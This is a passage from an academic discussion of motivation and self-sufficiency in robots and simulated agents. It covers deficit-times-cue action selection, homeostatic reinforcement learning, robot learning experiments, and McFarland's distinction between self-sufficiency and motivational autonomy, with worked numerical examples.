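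Cues reduce the problem. Suppose that both deficits are 50, and that a resource's cue is 1 when the animal is next to it and 0.5 when the animal is at the other resource. At the food, multiplying deficit by cue gives 50 for hunger and 25 for thirst. The animal keeps eating until its hunger has fallen to about 25, or slightly more because it gets thirstier as it eats. It then walks to the water, where the cues are reversed and favour staying to drink.

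Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, nevertheless object that the rule is purely reactive, does not look ahead, and cannot cope with the losses from switching between behaviours. The objection about switching seems too strong, since a cue that fades with distance does discourage unnecessary trips, though only roughly. In the example above, a robot with a work product of 20 and a charger cue of 0.3 sets off when its energy deficit reaches about 67. It then has 33 units left, which is plenty if the trip takes 5 units but too few if obstacles make it take 40.

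The product rule also ignores how fast a deficit grows. Tyrrell describes an animal that is shorter of food than of water and could reduce its food deficit faster than its water deficit, but would die of thirst before it starved. It may do better to drink, but under the product rule it would eat, at least until its water deficit had grown, and by then the water might be too far away.

Designers can deal with this in several ways. Wawerla and Vaughan's model of refuelling counts the time and energy each trip takes, so the robot must know or estimate both. Other approaches make the agent slower to switch goals. Bryson, in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, argues that animals have kept slow chemical signals such as hormones partly because they prevent dithering between high-level goals. A hormone level outlasts the nerve impulses that control individual movements, so it can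 keep an animal at one activity for a while. Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues resolve conflicts between needs with a mathematical landscape that has several wells. The system can stay in one well through small changes in its needs and moves to another when a larger change alters the landscape.

### The two-resource problem

In 1997 Spier and McFarland compared the product rule with four other strategies in simulation. The agent needed two resources, and neither could replace the other. They thought this was the right problem for studying decisions, because one resource would make it too simple and a third would add no further insight.

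The rival strategies were as follows:

- *Nearest first*: consume whichever resource is closest.
- *Largest deficit first*: consume the resource that the agent is shortest of, and search for it if it is out of view.
- *Lowest predicted cost*: work out what both deficits would be after travelling to a resource and consuming it, and choose the resource that leaves the smallest sum of squares.
- *Lowest predicted cost with a fallback*: do the same, but if the chosen resource is out of view, consume the closest one instead.

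The predictions in the last two strategies include the deficits that build up during travel. Suppose that the deficits are 60 for food and 30 for water, that a meal or a drink reduces the matching deficit by 20, and that each step adds one to both. Food is five steps away and water two. Going for the food leaves deficits of 45 and 35, whose squares add up to 3,250. Going for the water leaves 62 and 12, whose squares add up to 3,988. The agent chooses the smaller sum, so it goes for the food even though it is farther away.

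Spier and McFarland varied how far the agent could sense and how the resources were distributed. They concluded that the product rule did very well in every environment. The only strategy that beat it anywhere was lowest predicted cost with the fallback, and only when twenty resources were spread out rather than clumped and the agent could not sense far. Wawerla interpreted their graphs more cautiously, concluding that the strategy with the fallback generally did about as well as the product rule. Wawerla also judged that nearest first was usually somewhat worse but remarkably good for such a simple strategy, and that the other two strategies did very poorly.

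In these environments, taking an opportunity seems to have mattered more than forecasting the next step, which bears on the complaint that the product rule does not look ahead. Lowest predicted cost looks one step ahead and includes the journey, but it succeeded only once the agent could fall back on whatever was near. The forecast might have added little because, if the two resources reduce their deficits by similar amounts and the journeys are short, reducing the larger deficit nearly always gives the smallest sum of squares. The strategy then behaves much like largest deficit first, which also did badly.

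The success of nearest first complicates the case that motivation matters, since an agent using that strategy ignores its own condition. It can presumably survive as long as the two resources are well mixed. In a large clump of food with no water nearby, it could go on eating until it died of thirst. The comparison therefore supports using deficits, but it also suggests that much of the product rule's success came from the cue.

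Wawerla argues that the number of mutually exclusive actions, rather than the presence of two resources, makes such problems worth studying. A Fungus Eater that lives on fungi and also collects them for its employer would need only one resource. But if the fungi grew in several patches that gradually ran out, it would still face the difficult question of when to leave one patch for another. The problem becomes harder with more resources, because a robot that also needs water, or earns a reward for gold, has many more combinations to consider.

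Wawerla is right about difficulty in general, but Spier and McFarland's choice of two needs makes sense for studying motivation. With a single need, the same deficit appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a hungry robot and a nearly full one would go to the same patch, the one with the stronger cue. A robot needs at least two needs for its condition to affect which it puts first. The rule does not change with more than two, since the robot can compare any number of products of deficit and cue, but the order of its visits matters more. The number of possible orders rises from two for two places to 120 for five, and the rule does not compare them.

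### Basic cycles

McFarland and Spier implemented the product rule in robots of the kind Steels had described and used the state space to analyse their behaviour over a longer period. Such a robot repeats a *basic cycle* of working, finding energy and refuelling. In the simplest case, the space has two axes, energy and the money the robot earns. Working moves the robot's point towards more money and less energy. Searching for a charger uses energy and earns nothing. Refuelling restores energy and, if the robot has to pay for it, reduces its money.

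If the robot ends a round where it began, its path is a closed loop that it could in principle repeat forever. If it makes a profit, it starts the next round with more money, so the loop drifts harmlessly along the money axis. But if the loop drifts towards the lethal boundary, the robot cannot keep repeating it indefinitely, even if each round looks safe.

Suppose a robot starts with 100 units of charge. A period of work uses 40 units and earns 11 coins, finding the charger uses 15 units, and each coin buys 5. The robot can buy back exactly the 55 units it used. If the charger becomes harder to find and the search uses 20 units, the robot ends each round 5 units lower than it began. It reaches the charger with 40 units left in the first round, 35 in the second, and none in the ninth.

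The robot could survive by working longer. Work earns enough for 55 units of charge for every 40 it uses, so a longer spell can make up for the energy used in searching. If the robot works a third longer in each round, it uses about 53 units and earns enough for about 73, which covers the search as well. It can then sustain the cycle, but it reaches the charger with only 27 units left, and a delay it would have survived before might now drain its battery. There can therefore be a trade-off between sustaining the cycle and keeping a safe reserve of charge.

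Wawerla points out that the cycle includes a journey from work to the charger but none back to work. The robot normally earns nothing and gains no energy on the way back either. In the example, a return trip that used 10 units would turn the closed loop into a losing one. Wawerla also objects that the cycle describes a robot's behaviour but gives a designer no method for producing it. This is true, but the description is still useful as a test. The product rule responds to the robot's current deficits, and a robot can choose the larger product every time while its cycle drifts slowly towards the boundary.

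The cycle depends on the agent's internal workings as well as its surroundings. Cos, Canamero and colleagues (2013) tested a learning agent in environments with different distributions of resources. They found that how its motivational state changed the value of a reward strongly influenced how well its behaviour cycles adapted.

### Tyrrell's comparison

Most of this evidence comes from Spier and McFarland, who proposed the rule. Tyrrell had made a broader comparison at Edinburgh in 1993, before they published theirs. It did not include their exact rule, but it did include a closely related mechanism.

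Tyrrell's simulated animal had to find food and water, keep warm or cool, clean itself, avoid predators and dangerous places, return to its den at night and mate. Its score was the number of times it mated before it died. Tyrrell ran each mechanism about 6,600 times, split across four versions of the environment.

The relative of the product rule was a *drives* model. It calculates a strength for each need, selects the strongest and then chooses an action that serves it. In the initial version, the strength of the need for water depended only on the water deficit. The animal walked past good food and water unless the matching deficit happened to be the largest, it dithered, and it often broke off a sequence of actions before completing it. Tyrrell then changed the formula for water to

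strength = 0.95 × (deficit + deficit × stimulus)

where the stimulus measures how strongly the animal perceives or remembers water. There was also a small bonus for poor health and an upper limit. After similar changes for several other needs, the dithering and the broken sequences no longer occurred.

Tyrrell had considered the pure product and rejected it because an animal almost dead of thirst would not look for water unless it perceived some. Spier later solved the same problem with the ambient cue. The two solutions are closely related, because Tyrrell's formula, deficit plus deficit times stimulus, equals deficit times (1 + stimulus). Tyrrell's animal in effect had an ambient cue of 1, to which perception could add at most another 1. Seeing water could therefore at most double the attraction, which gave the deficits much more influence. With this formula, the robot in the earlier example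 would recharge with its battery still at 40, since 60 × 1.3 = 78 is greater than 30 × 1.8 = 54.

Tyrrell obtained these average scores:

| Mechanism | All four versions | Standard version | Version with altered perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | 8.31 | 8.09 | 3.61 |
| Drives | 6.23 | 6.44 | 3.29 |
| Hierarchical decisions | 6.11 | 6.69 | 3.48 |
| Lorenz | 2.71 | 2.39 | 1.40 |
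| Maes | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz compared a drive to water collecting in a reservoir, with external stimuli as weights that help to open a valve. His model adds need and opportunity, whereas the product rule multiplies them. Tyrrell blamed its low score partly on the reservoirs, because their levels did not track the animal's real deficits. The AI researcher Pattie Maes proposed a network in which activation spreads between possible actions. Her network did worst, partly because activation from an animal's needs reached preparatory actions, such as approaching food, through final ones, such as eating.

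The best mechanism was Tyrrell's extension of a design by the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton. Each need counts for or against individual actions, and the animal carries out the action with the best combined result instead of serving a single winning need. Suppose there is food to the west and a dangerous place to the north. A drives model that puts danger first sends the animal south, directly away from it. If both needs count, the animal can go west and reach the food without getting nearer to the danger. Steels had claimed a similar advantage for his robots, which could push against a box on the way to the charger.

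This result gives reason to doubt that an agent should decide which need comes first before it chooses an action. But the size of the advantage depends on the environment. When Tyrrell altered perception, partly by making vegetation hide more, the best three mechanisms scored nearly the same. The winning mechanism also had to be fixed, because in its original form the animal moved constantly, never ate or drank, and scored zero. Tyrrell tuned each mechanism by hand for about the same time, and cautioned that small differences in score were weak evidence.

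The drives model did well enough to suggest that combining deficits with perceived opportunities is a sound basis for choosing between needs. McFarland had objected in 1985 that low-priority activities such as grooming might never win a simple competition between motivations. They did win in Tyrrell's simulation, but only because Tyrrell had adjusted the formulas until each activity occurred about as often as it should.

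Some needs did not fit the scheme. A predator is dangerous whether or not the animal is short of anything, and multiplying by a deficit of zero would make the animal ignore it. Tyrrell therefore gave the need to escape a strength of 0.99 whenever a predator was clearly visible and close. McFarland's account is most convincing for needs such as energy and water, which the agent uses up and has to replace.

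### Balancing needs and wanting

When a robot follows the product rule, its response to a lamp also depends on its battery and on what else it could do. Someone who knows the deficits and cues can explain why the robot stopped working and what it would have done with a fuller battery. Desires play a similar part in explanations of human behaviour. They vary in strength, compete with one another and give way when a better opportunity comes along. The rule models this competition well.

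But wanting something involves more than having a tendency of a certain strength to pursue it. A thirsty person soon loses interest in a tap that turns out to be dry. If an experimenter disconnects the robot's charger but leaves the lamp on, the energy deficit remains large and the cue remains strong, so the robot keeps choosing the dead charger until it runs out of power. The rule doesn't take into account whether following the lamp has ever reduced the deficit. Spier's later learning model addressed this by letting an agent learn what an action yields.

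Balancing competing needs is also too common to count, by itself, as evidence of wanting. A controller for an irrigation system with one pump and two fields could follow the same rule. Each field's deficit would be its dryness, and its cue would be the rate at which the pump can supply it. The controller would water the drier field unless water reached the other one much faster. Few people would say that the controller wants the fields to be wet, and adding a third field would hardly change that.

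The robot and the controller balance needs in the same way, but they differ in whose needs they balance. The battery is part of the robot, which stops if the battery runs down, whereas the fields are not part of the controller. That difference may well be important, but it does not change the balancing. In the worked example, the robot multiplied both deficits by their cues in exactly the same way, although the energy deficit of 60 came from a battery that was running down and the work deficit of 30 was a number that a designer had decided the robot should keep.

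## How a robot can judge what is good for it

The designers of the robots described so far decided which signals should strengthen which motivation. A robot that has to work out these connections itself needs an internal standard of value to tell whether a change in its behaviour has helped it. This standard must be a quantity that the robot can measure in itself and that rises when things go well. For a battery-powered robot the obvious candidate is its charge, which Steels tried in simulation a few years after the first Brussels experiment.

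### Learning to fight the lamps

In *Discovering the competitors*, Steels (1996) put a robot into a simulated version of the Brussels arena, where it had to discover that it could stay viable only by fighting the lamps. Steels (1997) continued the work in *A selectionist mechanism for autonomous behavior acquisition*, with an arena that put the robot under increasing pressure. In both studies the robot learned by variation and selection, much as a species evolves, but within a single lifetime.

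As Wawerla explains, Steels called the things that varied *benes*, by analogy with genes. Each bene is a link that pulls a target quantity, such as the motivation to line up with the charging station, towards the value of a source quantity, such as the battery level, or towards its inverse. A link works only while the source is rising or only while it is falling, so four links are possible between any source and target. The 1997 robot had two sources, its battery level and a sensor for contact with the charging station, and three targets, the strengths of its built-in behaviours: driving forwards, lining up with the charging station and lining up with a lamp. It therefore had 24 links in all.

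A single link between a robot's battery level and its charging motivation can produce something like hunger and satiety. Suppose that whenever the battery level is falling, the link pulls the motivation towards 1 minus that level, with both measured from 0 to 1. At a battery level of 0.3, the target is 0.7. If the motivation starts at 0.2 and closes a tenth of the gap at each step, it rises to 0.25, then to about 0.3, and the robot turns more and more towards the charger. While the robot charges, the battery level is rising, so the link does nothing and the motivation stays high. Once the nearly full battery starts to drain again, the link pulls the motivation down towards zero and the robot wanders off.

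The robot tested the links as follows:

1. It picked a source and a target at random.
2. It added one of the four possible links between them to the set it had already established, which was empty at the start.
3. It ran with this set for a short time and recorded its highest and lowest energy levels.
4. It kept the new link if the midpoint between the two levels was higher than before, and otherwise dropped it.

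If the battery level ranged from 30 to 60 before the new link and from 40 to 70 with it, the midpoint rose from 45 to 55, so the link stayed.

A robot that has not learned to recharge would soon run down, so Steels started it in a small arena where it was likely to touch the charging station by accident. The arena had only a few lamps at first, and they recovered slowly. It became harder later. Steels compared this to the sheltered conditions in which many young animals start out. Sheltering the robot makes its errors less harmful, but it also makes it harder to tell which links are useful. If the robot often reaches the charger by accident, its charge may rise while it is testing a useless link.

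Steels reports examples of behaviour that the simulated robot acquired in this way. The robot discovered less than the 1996 title suggests, since it already had a behaviour for lining up with lamps and only had to learn when to use it. Steels had also decided in advance that a higher energy range was better. But the scoring rule contained nothing about lamps, and attacking them uses energy. If the robot learned to attack them because doing so improved its charge, it had learned something about its world that was not in the scoring rule.

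The midpoint is a questionable standard, though. A battery that swings between 5 and 100 has a midpoint of 52.5, and one that stays between 40 and 60 has a midpoint of 50. The rule would rate the first pattern higher, even though the robot came within five units of stopping permanently. The lowest level alone would have been a better measure of viability.

### Birk's faster signal

In Wawerla's account, Birk objected that the highest and lowest levels over a trial are a long-term measure, suitable for making a safe robot more efficient but too slow for one close to the lethal boundary. A robot with two minutes of charge left would run out before a five-minute trial ended. Birk also argued that what the robot learns depends largely on the length of the trial. For example, a robot that fights lamps uses energy at once but benefits only when it next charges, so a short trial could measure the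 energy used and miss the benefit.

Birk therefore added a second signal, based on changes in energy consumption. When a robot pushes against an obstacle, its motors draw more current, and the robot treats the increase as bad. When it makes contact with the charging station, it takes less current from the battery, and it treats the decrease as good. Both changes show up almost immediately.

In the Brussels arena, ramming a lamp box loads the motors much as ramming a wall does, so the fast signal would penalize the work that keeps the charging station supplied and favor standing still. A robot with both signals needs a way to settle conflicts between them, and only a test could show whether Birk's design did so successfully. Wawerla found no performance results in Birk's 1998 paper, which left it unclear whether Birk had run the system at all, in simulation or on a robot.

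### Learning what an action yields

Spier and McFarland used learning for another purpose. Their agent still chose between activities by need and opportunity, but it now had to learn how available and accessible each resource was. Wawerla describes the set-up as a simulated Skinner box, the chamber in which psychologists train animals to press levers for food. The agent could operate two devices, each of which delivered one of two resources, and each resource reduced the agent's deficits by a certain amount.

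The agent learned by the *delta rule*, which moves an estimate part of the way towards each new observation:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observation − old estimate)

Because the resource arrived some time after the action, the agent also kept *eligibility traces*, fading records of its recent actions, so that it could credit the right one.

This kind of learning would help with a charger whose lamp still shines although it no longer supplies current. In an earlier example, a robot with its battery at 15 had a product of 25.5 for recharging and 20 for work. Suppose the robot also multiplies the product for recharging by an estimate of what docking yields, which starts at 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, one fruitless visit lowers the estimate to 0.8 and the product to 20.4. A second lowers them to 0.64 and about 16, which is below the 20 for work, so the robot gives up on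 the charger. Its energy deficit would have grown in the meantime, so it might need another visit or two before it gave up.

Spier argued that the model could explain *outcome devaluation*. A rat that has learned to press a lever for a food will press it less after the food has made it ill. Wawerla was only partly convinced, because the simulations clearly showed the agent learning accessibility, but not availability. To devalue a resource, Spier also set its availability to zero in the agent's memory instead of "poisoning" the agent, so the agent did not have to find out through its own body, as a rat does, that the food had become bad for it.

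Spier's agent learned facts about its surroundings without changing its motivations, whereas Steels's robot changed what its motivations responded to. Neither could revise the standard by which it learned. Spier's agent worked to reduce the deficits it had from the start, and Steels's robot kept whatever raised its energy range.

### The automaton and hedonic views

McFarland described two ways in which an animal might settle competing demands. On the *automaton view*, the animal adjusts automatically, and the whole system is tuned so that its adjustments amount to the best compromise. An observer can work out what quantity the animal is maximising, but the quantity is only implicit in the animal's design. On the *hedonic view*, feelings of pleasure and displeasure from various parts of the body combine, and the animal acts to get the most pleasure and the least displeasure. Here the quantity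 is explicit. For McFarland, a representation is explicit only if it has a physically identifiable bearer and something or someone uses the information it carries.

The physiologist Michel Cabanac studied how people trade money against comfort and taste, by accepting money to endure discomfort or paying for tastier sandwiches. He believed that trade-offs against money must involve a conscious mental component. McFarland doubted this because an unconscious process could apparently play the same role as a conscious motive.

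One can inspect a robot's program to see whether it calculates a measure of what is good for it. A robot that multiplies deficits by cues fits the automaton view because it never calculates the total cost of its unmet needs, which appears only in the mathematics that justifies the rule. Steels's learning robot did calculate its standard. It stored the midpoint of its energy range and used the number to decide which links to keep, so the quantity was explicit in something close to McFarland's sense. This is no reason to think that the robot enjoyed a high midpoint. McFarland's contrast combines the question of what a robot represents with the question of whether it feels anything, and inspecting the program can answer only the first.

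### Reward as the reduction of a deficit

*Reinforcement learning* makes the maximised quantity explicit from the outset. The agent tries out actions and learns to choose those that bring it the most reward over time, where reward is simply a number. Usually the designer attaches the number to an outcome in the world, such as reaching a target. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which Keramati and Gutkin introduced in 2011, the number comes from the agent's own condition. Every state variable has a *set point*, its best level, and the *drive*, *D*, measures how far the agent is from its set points overall. As *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) explains, the reward is proportional to the change in drive from one time step to the next. In the simplest case,

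*r*ₜ = *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁

so the agent earns a positive reward when its drive falls and a negative one when it rises.

The agent looks ahead because it tries to maximise the sum of all its future rewards, not just the next one. In this sum each reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor γ per step that lies between 0 and 1. The discounted rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ = *D*₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ*D*ₜ₊₁

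The starting drive *D*₀ is fixed, so the agent can increase its total reward only by keeping its later drives low. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) credits this equivalence to Keramati and Gutkin. Without discounting, the intermediate terms of a finite run would cancel, leaving only the difference between the first and last drives. An agent that nearly starved halfway through would then earn the same total reward as one that stayed comfortable throughout, if both ended in the same condition.

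The formula for the drive also determines how needs affect one another. Suppose the drive *D* is the straight-line distance from the set points, √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²), and a meal reduces an agent's food deficit from 30 to 20. If the agent is not thirsty, the drive also falls from 30 to 20, so the meal is worth 10. If it also has a water deficit of 40, the drive falls only from 50 to about 44.7, and the same meal is worth about 5.3. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) derives this effect, in which one unmet need lowers the reward for satisfying another. But if the designer leaves out the square root, the meal is worth 500 whether or not the agent is thirsty.

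Eating past the set point raises the drive again, so the agent receives a penalty, which seems sensible for food. But as *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) points out, an overfed agent would also earn a reward for making itself hungrier until it was back at the set point, which sated animals do not seem to do. Counting only shortages avoids this problem. The same paper derives Keramati and Gutkin's reward from a general theorem about agents that keep a running stock of some quantity. The reward is therefore not arbitrary, given the aim of minimising drive, but the mathematics does not determine the set points or the measure of distance.

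Designers can also give each need its own sub-agent instead of combining the needs into a single total. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an extension in which each sub-agent learns to serve its need and competes with the others over what the agent does next.

The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* have "vulnerable" simulated bodies, meaning that an agent finds it harder to look after itself as its condition worsens. An agent can learn from experience that a neglected deficit is harder to correct, which gives it a reason to act early that is not written into the reward formula. In one condition, each agent also observes its partner's internal state. Seeing that its partner is hungry gives an agent no reason to help if its reward depends only on its own drive.

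### A learner with three needs

In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013) tested a related kind of reward on a simulated agent with three needs. The agent could eat, rest in a shelter, or interact with objects to relieve its restlessness. It wandered until it met an object and then chose one of the three behaviours. A set of small neural networks, the actor, scored the behaviours, and another network, the critic, predicted future reward. The agent took the highest-scoring behaviour 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

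For a single need, the reward comes down to

*r* = (*d*before − *d*after) / *d*after

multiplied by a factor for how often the agent meets objects. If eating lowers hunger from 0.8 to 0.7, the reward before that factor is about 0.14, but if it lowers hunger from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is 1. The same meal is worth seven times as much to the agent that is nearly full. This is odd, since Cos and colleagues start from the observation that food becomes less pleasant as an animal fills up. With a drive equal to the squared deficit, the hungrier agent would get five times the reward of the other, 0.15 against 0.03.

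They ran the agent twenty times in each of three environments:

| Environment | What objects offered | Behaviours needed to satisfy all needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Every object served every need | 11 |
| Abundant | Half were food and half shelter; all relieved restlessness | 18 |
| Scarce | Each object served only one need | 26 |

With practice, the agent developed different strategies in different environments. In the ideal environment, its choices came to match its most urgent need 72% of the time, up from about 20% at the start, and in the abundant environment they did so about 65% of the time. In the scarce environment, it mostly did whatever the nearest object allowed. This is reasonable, because a tired agent that finds only food is better off eating than trying to rest when it can't. Its behaviours there achieved on average 0.54 of the possible benefit, compared with 0.88 in the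 abundant environment, but its deficits ended up about equally low.

The study's most interesting result is the shift from following needs to following opportunities, which nobody had programmed. The evidence that the special reward caused this shift is weaker, because Cos and colleagues did not run an agent with a fixed reward in the same environments. They compared their agent with two hypothetical policies, always serving the greatest need and always using the nearest object. An ordinary reward for eating or resting successfully might have produced a similar shift.

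The designers also supplied some of the agent's judgement themselves, although they call its reward "subjective". They chose the set points and gave the agent a figure for how common objects were, which they suggest a later agent could estimate for itself. The factor based on this figure is confusing, because the text describes halving rewards in the ideal environment and multiplying them by ten in the scarce one, but the published formula gives factors of 0.53 and 0.91. The agent also practised from random starting conditions to which the experimenters repeatedly reset it, and a robot with one battery cannot practise this way.

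### Pleasure on a walking robot

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, gave a simulated pleasure hormone to a physical robot, a small two-legged humanoid called Nao. In an arena two metres square, red balls served as food and green balls as drink. The robot's hunger and thirst were numbers from 0 to 100 that rose by 0.4 a second, and each "bite" lowered one of them by 10. If either reached 100, the robot counted as dead. Both started at 20, so it had three minutes and twenty seconds to find food and drink.

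The strength of each motivation was

motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

where the cue was the apparent size of the largest matching ball in view. Tyrrell's simulated animal had used a formula of the same form. The new element was the weight α, which determined how strongly the sight of a ball affected the robot. In three conditions it stayed at 0.1, 0.35 or 0.6. In the fourth it depended on the hormone.

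The robot released the hormone when its rate of improvement increased, for example when a deficit that had been rising or holding steady began to fall. A bite released about 16 units on top of a background level of 10, which raised α from 0.1 to 0.26. The extra hormone then decayed with a half-life of 3.3 seconds.

Lewis and Cañamero calculated the robot's discomfort as 100 − √((100 − *d*₁)(100 − *d*₂)), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its food and drink deficits. If a robot died of thirst but had no food deficit, this formula would give a discomfort of 100, whereas an average would give only 50. They ran each condition ten times, for up to six minutes per run, in an open arena with plenty of food and drink. They then repeated the runs with a box in the middle of the arena, food on one side and drink on the other.

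| Weight α | Discomfort, open arena | Discomfort, divided arena | Deaths in ten runs, divided arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Set by the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

No robot died in the open arena. In the divided arena, a robot with the lowest weight left each resource too soon and almost always died. A robot with the highest weight was the most comfortable on average but died more often than one with the middle weight, although ten runs per condition are too few to be sure of that difference. Lewis and Cañamero explain that the robot with the highest weight tended to keep reducing its smaller deficit while the larger one approached the limit. A robot that judged its own settings by average comfort might therefore choose a more dangerous one.

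The hormone did not improve survival over the middle weight, but it changed the robot's behaviour in a way that no fixed weight could. With a fixed weight, a robot that persisted longer at a ball was also more easily distracted by other balls on its way. With the hormone, the robot could persist at a ball without being so easily distracted on the way to one, because the hormone's level was high just after a bite, with the ball still in front of the robot, and low during the search. Lewis and Cañamero had not tuned the hormone's settings, so a robot with better settings might have survived more often.

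In a third experiment they made drink scarce, with two green balls and six red ones, and added a burst of hormone unrelated to nourishment, as if one resource simply tasted good. Without the burst, four of ten robots died. With a burst for drinking, one died, and with a burst for eating, three. If the burst for drinking made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur by chance in about three comparisons out of ten. Discomfort followed the same order, at 57.6 without the burst, 52.2 with the burst for eating and 50.1 with the burst for drinking.

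The Nao robot does not fit the hedonic view, despite its pleasure hormone. It stored the hormone level as an explicit number, but raising that number was not a goal of the program. The hormone only changed how strongly the robot responded to what it saw. The agent that Cos and colleagues built comes closer, because it learned to maximise a number that stood for its own improvement. Lewis and Cañamero knew that drink was scarce and assigned the extra pleasure themselves, so the Nao did not discover the scarcity and come to like drink more. They also recharged its real battery between runs, so the robot still had power when it "died of thirst".

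### Adjusting the standard

In 2006, Konidaris and Barto built an agent that could itself adjust how much each of its needs counted, which neither Steels's robot nor Spier's agent could do. Its reward was a sum of drives, each with a weight that expressed its priority and changed over time. According to Cos and colleagues, the agent came to give extra weight to needs whose resources were scarce, which could help it adapt. The designers still supplied the rule for changing the weights.

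Having an internal signal does not guarantee that it stands for a need. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) gives its agents a motivational signal

*M* = ξ₁(1 − *b*) + ξ₂*τ*

where *b* is the fraction of battery charge left, *τ* is the fraction of the mission time that has passed, and the two weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ say how much each counts. The signal adjusts how the agent learns and decides, and the paper reports that behaviour becomes more economical as resources tighten. It compares the time term to an animal's growing urgency the longer it has gone without food. But a meal ends an animal's fast, whereas recharging does not turn back the mission clock. With equal weights of 0.5, an agent with a full battery halfway through its mission has a signal of 0.25, and so does an agent with a half-empty battery at the start. Only the second has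 any need to recharge.

In 2005, Damoulas and colleagues used simulated evolution to set the standard by which agents judged what was good for them. According to Cos and colleagues, a genetic algorithm varied how agents valued the effects of their actions on their own bodies, and the agents then learned using those values. Only a small fraction behaved in a way that kept their internal state stable, and these passed their values on to the next generation. The experimenters did not have to specify how much a meal was worth, but they still decided which agents would reproduce.

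## Motivational autonomy and how it differs from self-sufficiency

Wawerla uses NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers to show that a self-sufficient robot need not be very autonomous. The rovers, which landed in 2004, got their energy from sunlight but moved only when mission control in Pasadena told them to. Roboticists often treat "self-sufficiency" and "autonomy" as synonyms, and some use "energy autonomy" for either. Wawerla follows McFarland's 1994 definition of autonomy.

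By definition, an autonomous agent must have some degree of motivation and cognition, organised so that an outsider cannot learn enough to control the agent. Motivational autonomy is the part of this freedom from outside control that concerns which need or activity the agent puts first.

### Why control takes knowledge

A visitor can control a doorbell knowing only that pressing the button makes it ring. An agent whose needs change is harder to control because the same stimulus can have different effects at different times. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe point out in *Autonomy* that if an agent responds differently while its surroundings stay the same, the difference must come from its internal state. An outsider therefore has to know that state as well as the stimulus to control the agent.

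An experimenter might try to lure a Brussels robot away from the charging station with a yellow lamp on the other side. In the control cycle worked out earlier, the station's blue light changed each wheel's speed by 10 when the battery was low. Yellow light had a weight of 0.2, so the lamp would outweigh the blue light only if the readings of the two yellow sensors differed by more than 50. With a nearly full battery, the blue light changed each wheel's speed by only 1, so a difference of just over 5 would be enough. The experimenter can't tell whether a given lamp will work without knowing the battery level, but can set the lamp accordingly once the level is known.

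Changing needs therefore protect an agent from control only as long as the outsider can't find out about them. An outsider could learn this robot's needs by reading a battery gauge. An animal's hunger is harder to measure, and an animal has many other needs that compete with it. Learning makes control harder too, because the outsider would also have to know each robot's history. Two robots with the same charge may react differently to the same lamp if one of them has learned that this charger no longer works.

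McFarland presumably included cognition for a similar reason. An animal that remembers a trap, or can foresee one, is harder to catch than one that just follows the smell of the bait. In his later work, McFarland reserved the word "cognition" for processes that manipulate explicit representations, which is a demanding standard for a robot built from light sensors and bumpers.

### Energy, motivational and mental autonomy

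In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), McFarland distinguishes energy autonomy, motivational autonomy and mental autonomy. The book starts with an imaginary robot night watchman that has to identify intruders and call for help when necessary. The robot also has to save energy for the next night, so it budgets its activities. McFarland then adds abilities to the design, aiming for a robot that people could hold accountable and to which things matter.

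The watchman has to decide how to divide its charge among its tasks. Suppose it starts a ten-hour night with 100 units and needs 20 at dawn to get back to its charger. Patrolling uses 12 units an hour and standing watch uses 2, so it can patrol for six hours and stand watch for four. If it spends an extra 20 units investigating a noise, it has to give up two hours of patrolling. A robot that obeyed an order to patrol all night would need 120 units and would run out of charge before morning.

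Energy autonomy concerns where the robot watchman gets its charge. Ieropoulos uses a similar term, "energetic autonomy", for what is essentially self-sufficiency. Motivational autonomy concerns whether an outsider can control when the watchman patrols, rests or recharges. Mental autonomy requires a mind, and McFarland thought it was not yet clear from the evidence whether even his dog had explicit beliefs.

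The watchman robot's energy budget gives it a reason to refuse some orders, but doesn't by itself make it motivationally autonomous. If the owner knows the robot's charge and how much energy each task uses, she can predict when it will refuse, and she can get it to patrol more by moving the charger closer.

### Hard cases

An agent's ability to meet its own needs is separate from its freedom from outside control, and many familiar machines and animals have one without the other.

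| Agent | Does it meet its own needs? | Can an outsider control what it does? |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | It gets its own energy | Yes, by radio |
| Robot whose owner fuels it but gives it no orders | No | Perhaps, through the fuel |
| Self-docking vacuum cleaner | It recharges itself, but people maintain it | Yes, with a button or an app |
| Humanoid that changes its own battery | It changes the battery, but its owner provides the power | Yes, by assigning its work |
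| Brussels robot | Yes in its arena, though perhaps only with a companion | Yes, with the right knowledge and access to the lamps |
| Working sheepdog | Its owner feeds it | Largely, if the handler knows the dog |

The two Mars rovers were clearly self-sufficient but not autonomous, although their self-sufficiency depended on the Martian weather. One of them, Opportunity, stopped communicating in 2018 when a dust storm blocked its sunlight. Engineers nevertheless use "autonomous" so broadly that, as Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo note, it can cover even a remotely controlled Mars explorer.

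Researchers who study how people and robots interact generally define autonomy more narrowly. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, their predominant definition is the degree to which a robot works without continuous supervision or intervention by a human operator. By this standard a robot vacuum cleaner is highly autonomous, since it can clean a flat while everyone is out. But a washing machine also runs unsupervised, even though it does exactly what its owner selected. McFarland's definition concerns whether anyone could control the machine, even if nobody is currently trying to.

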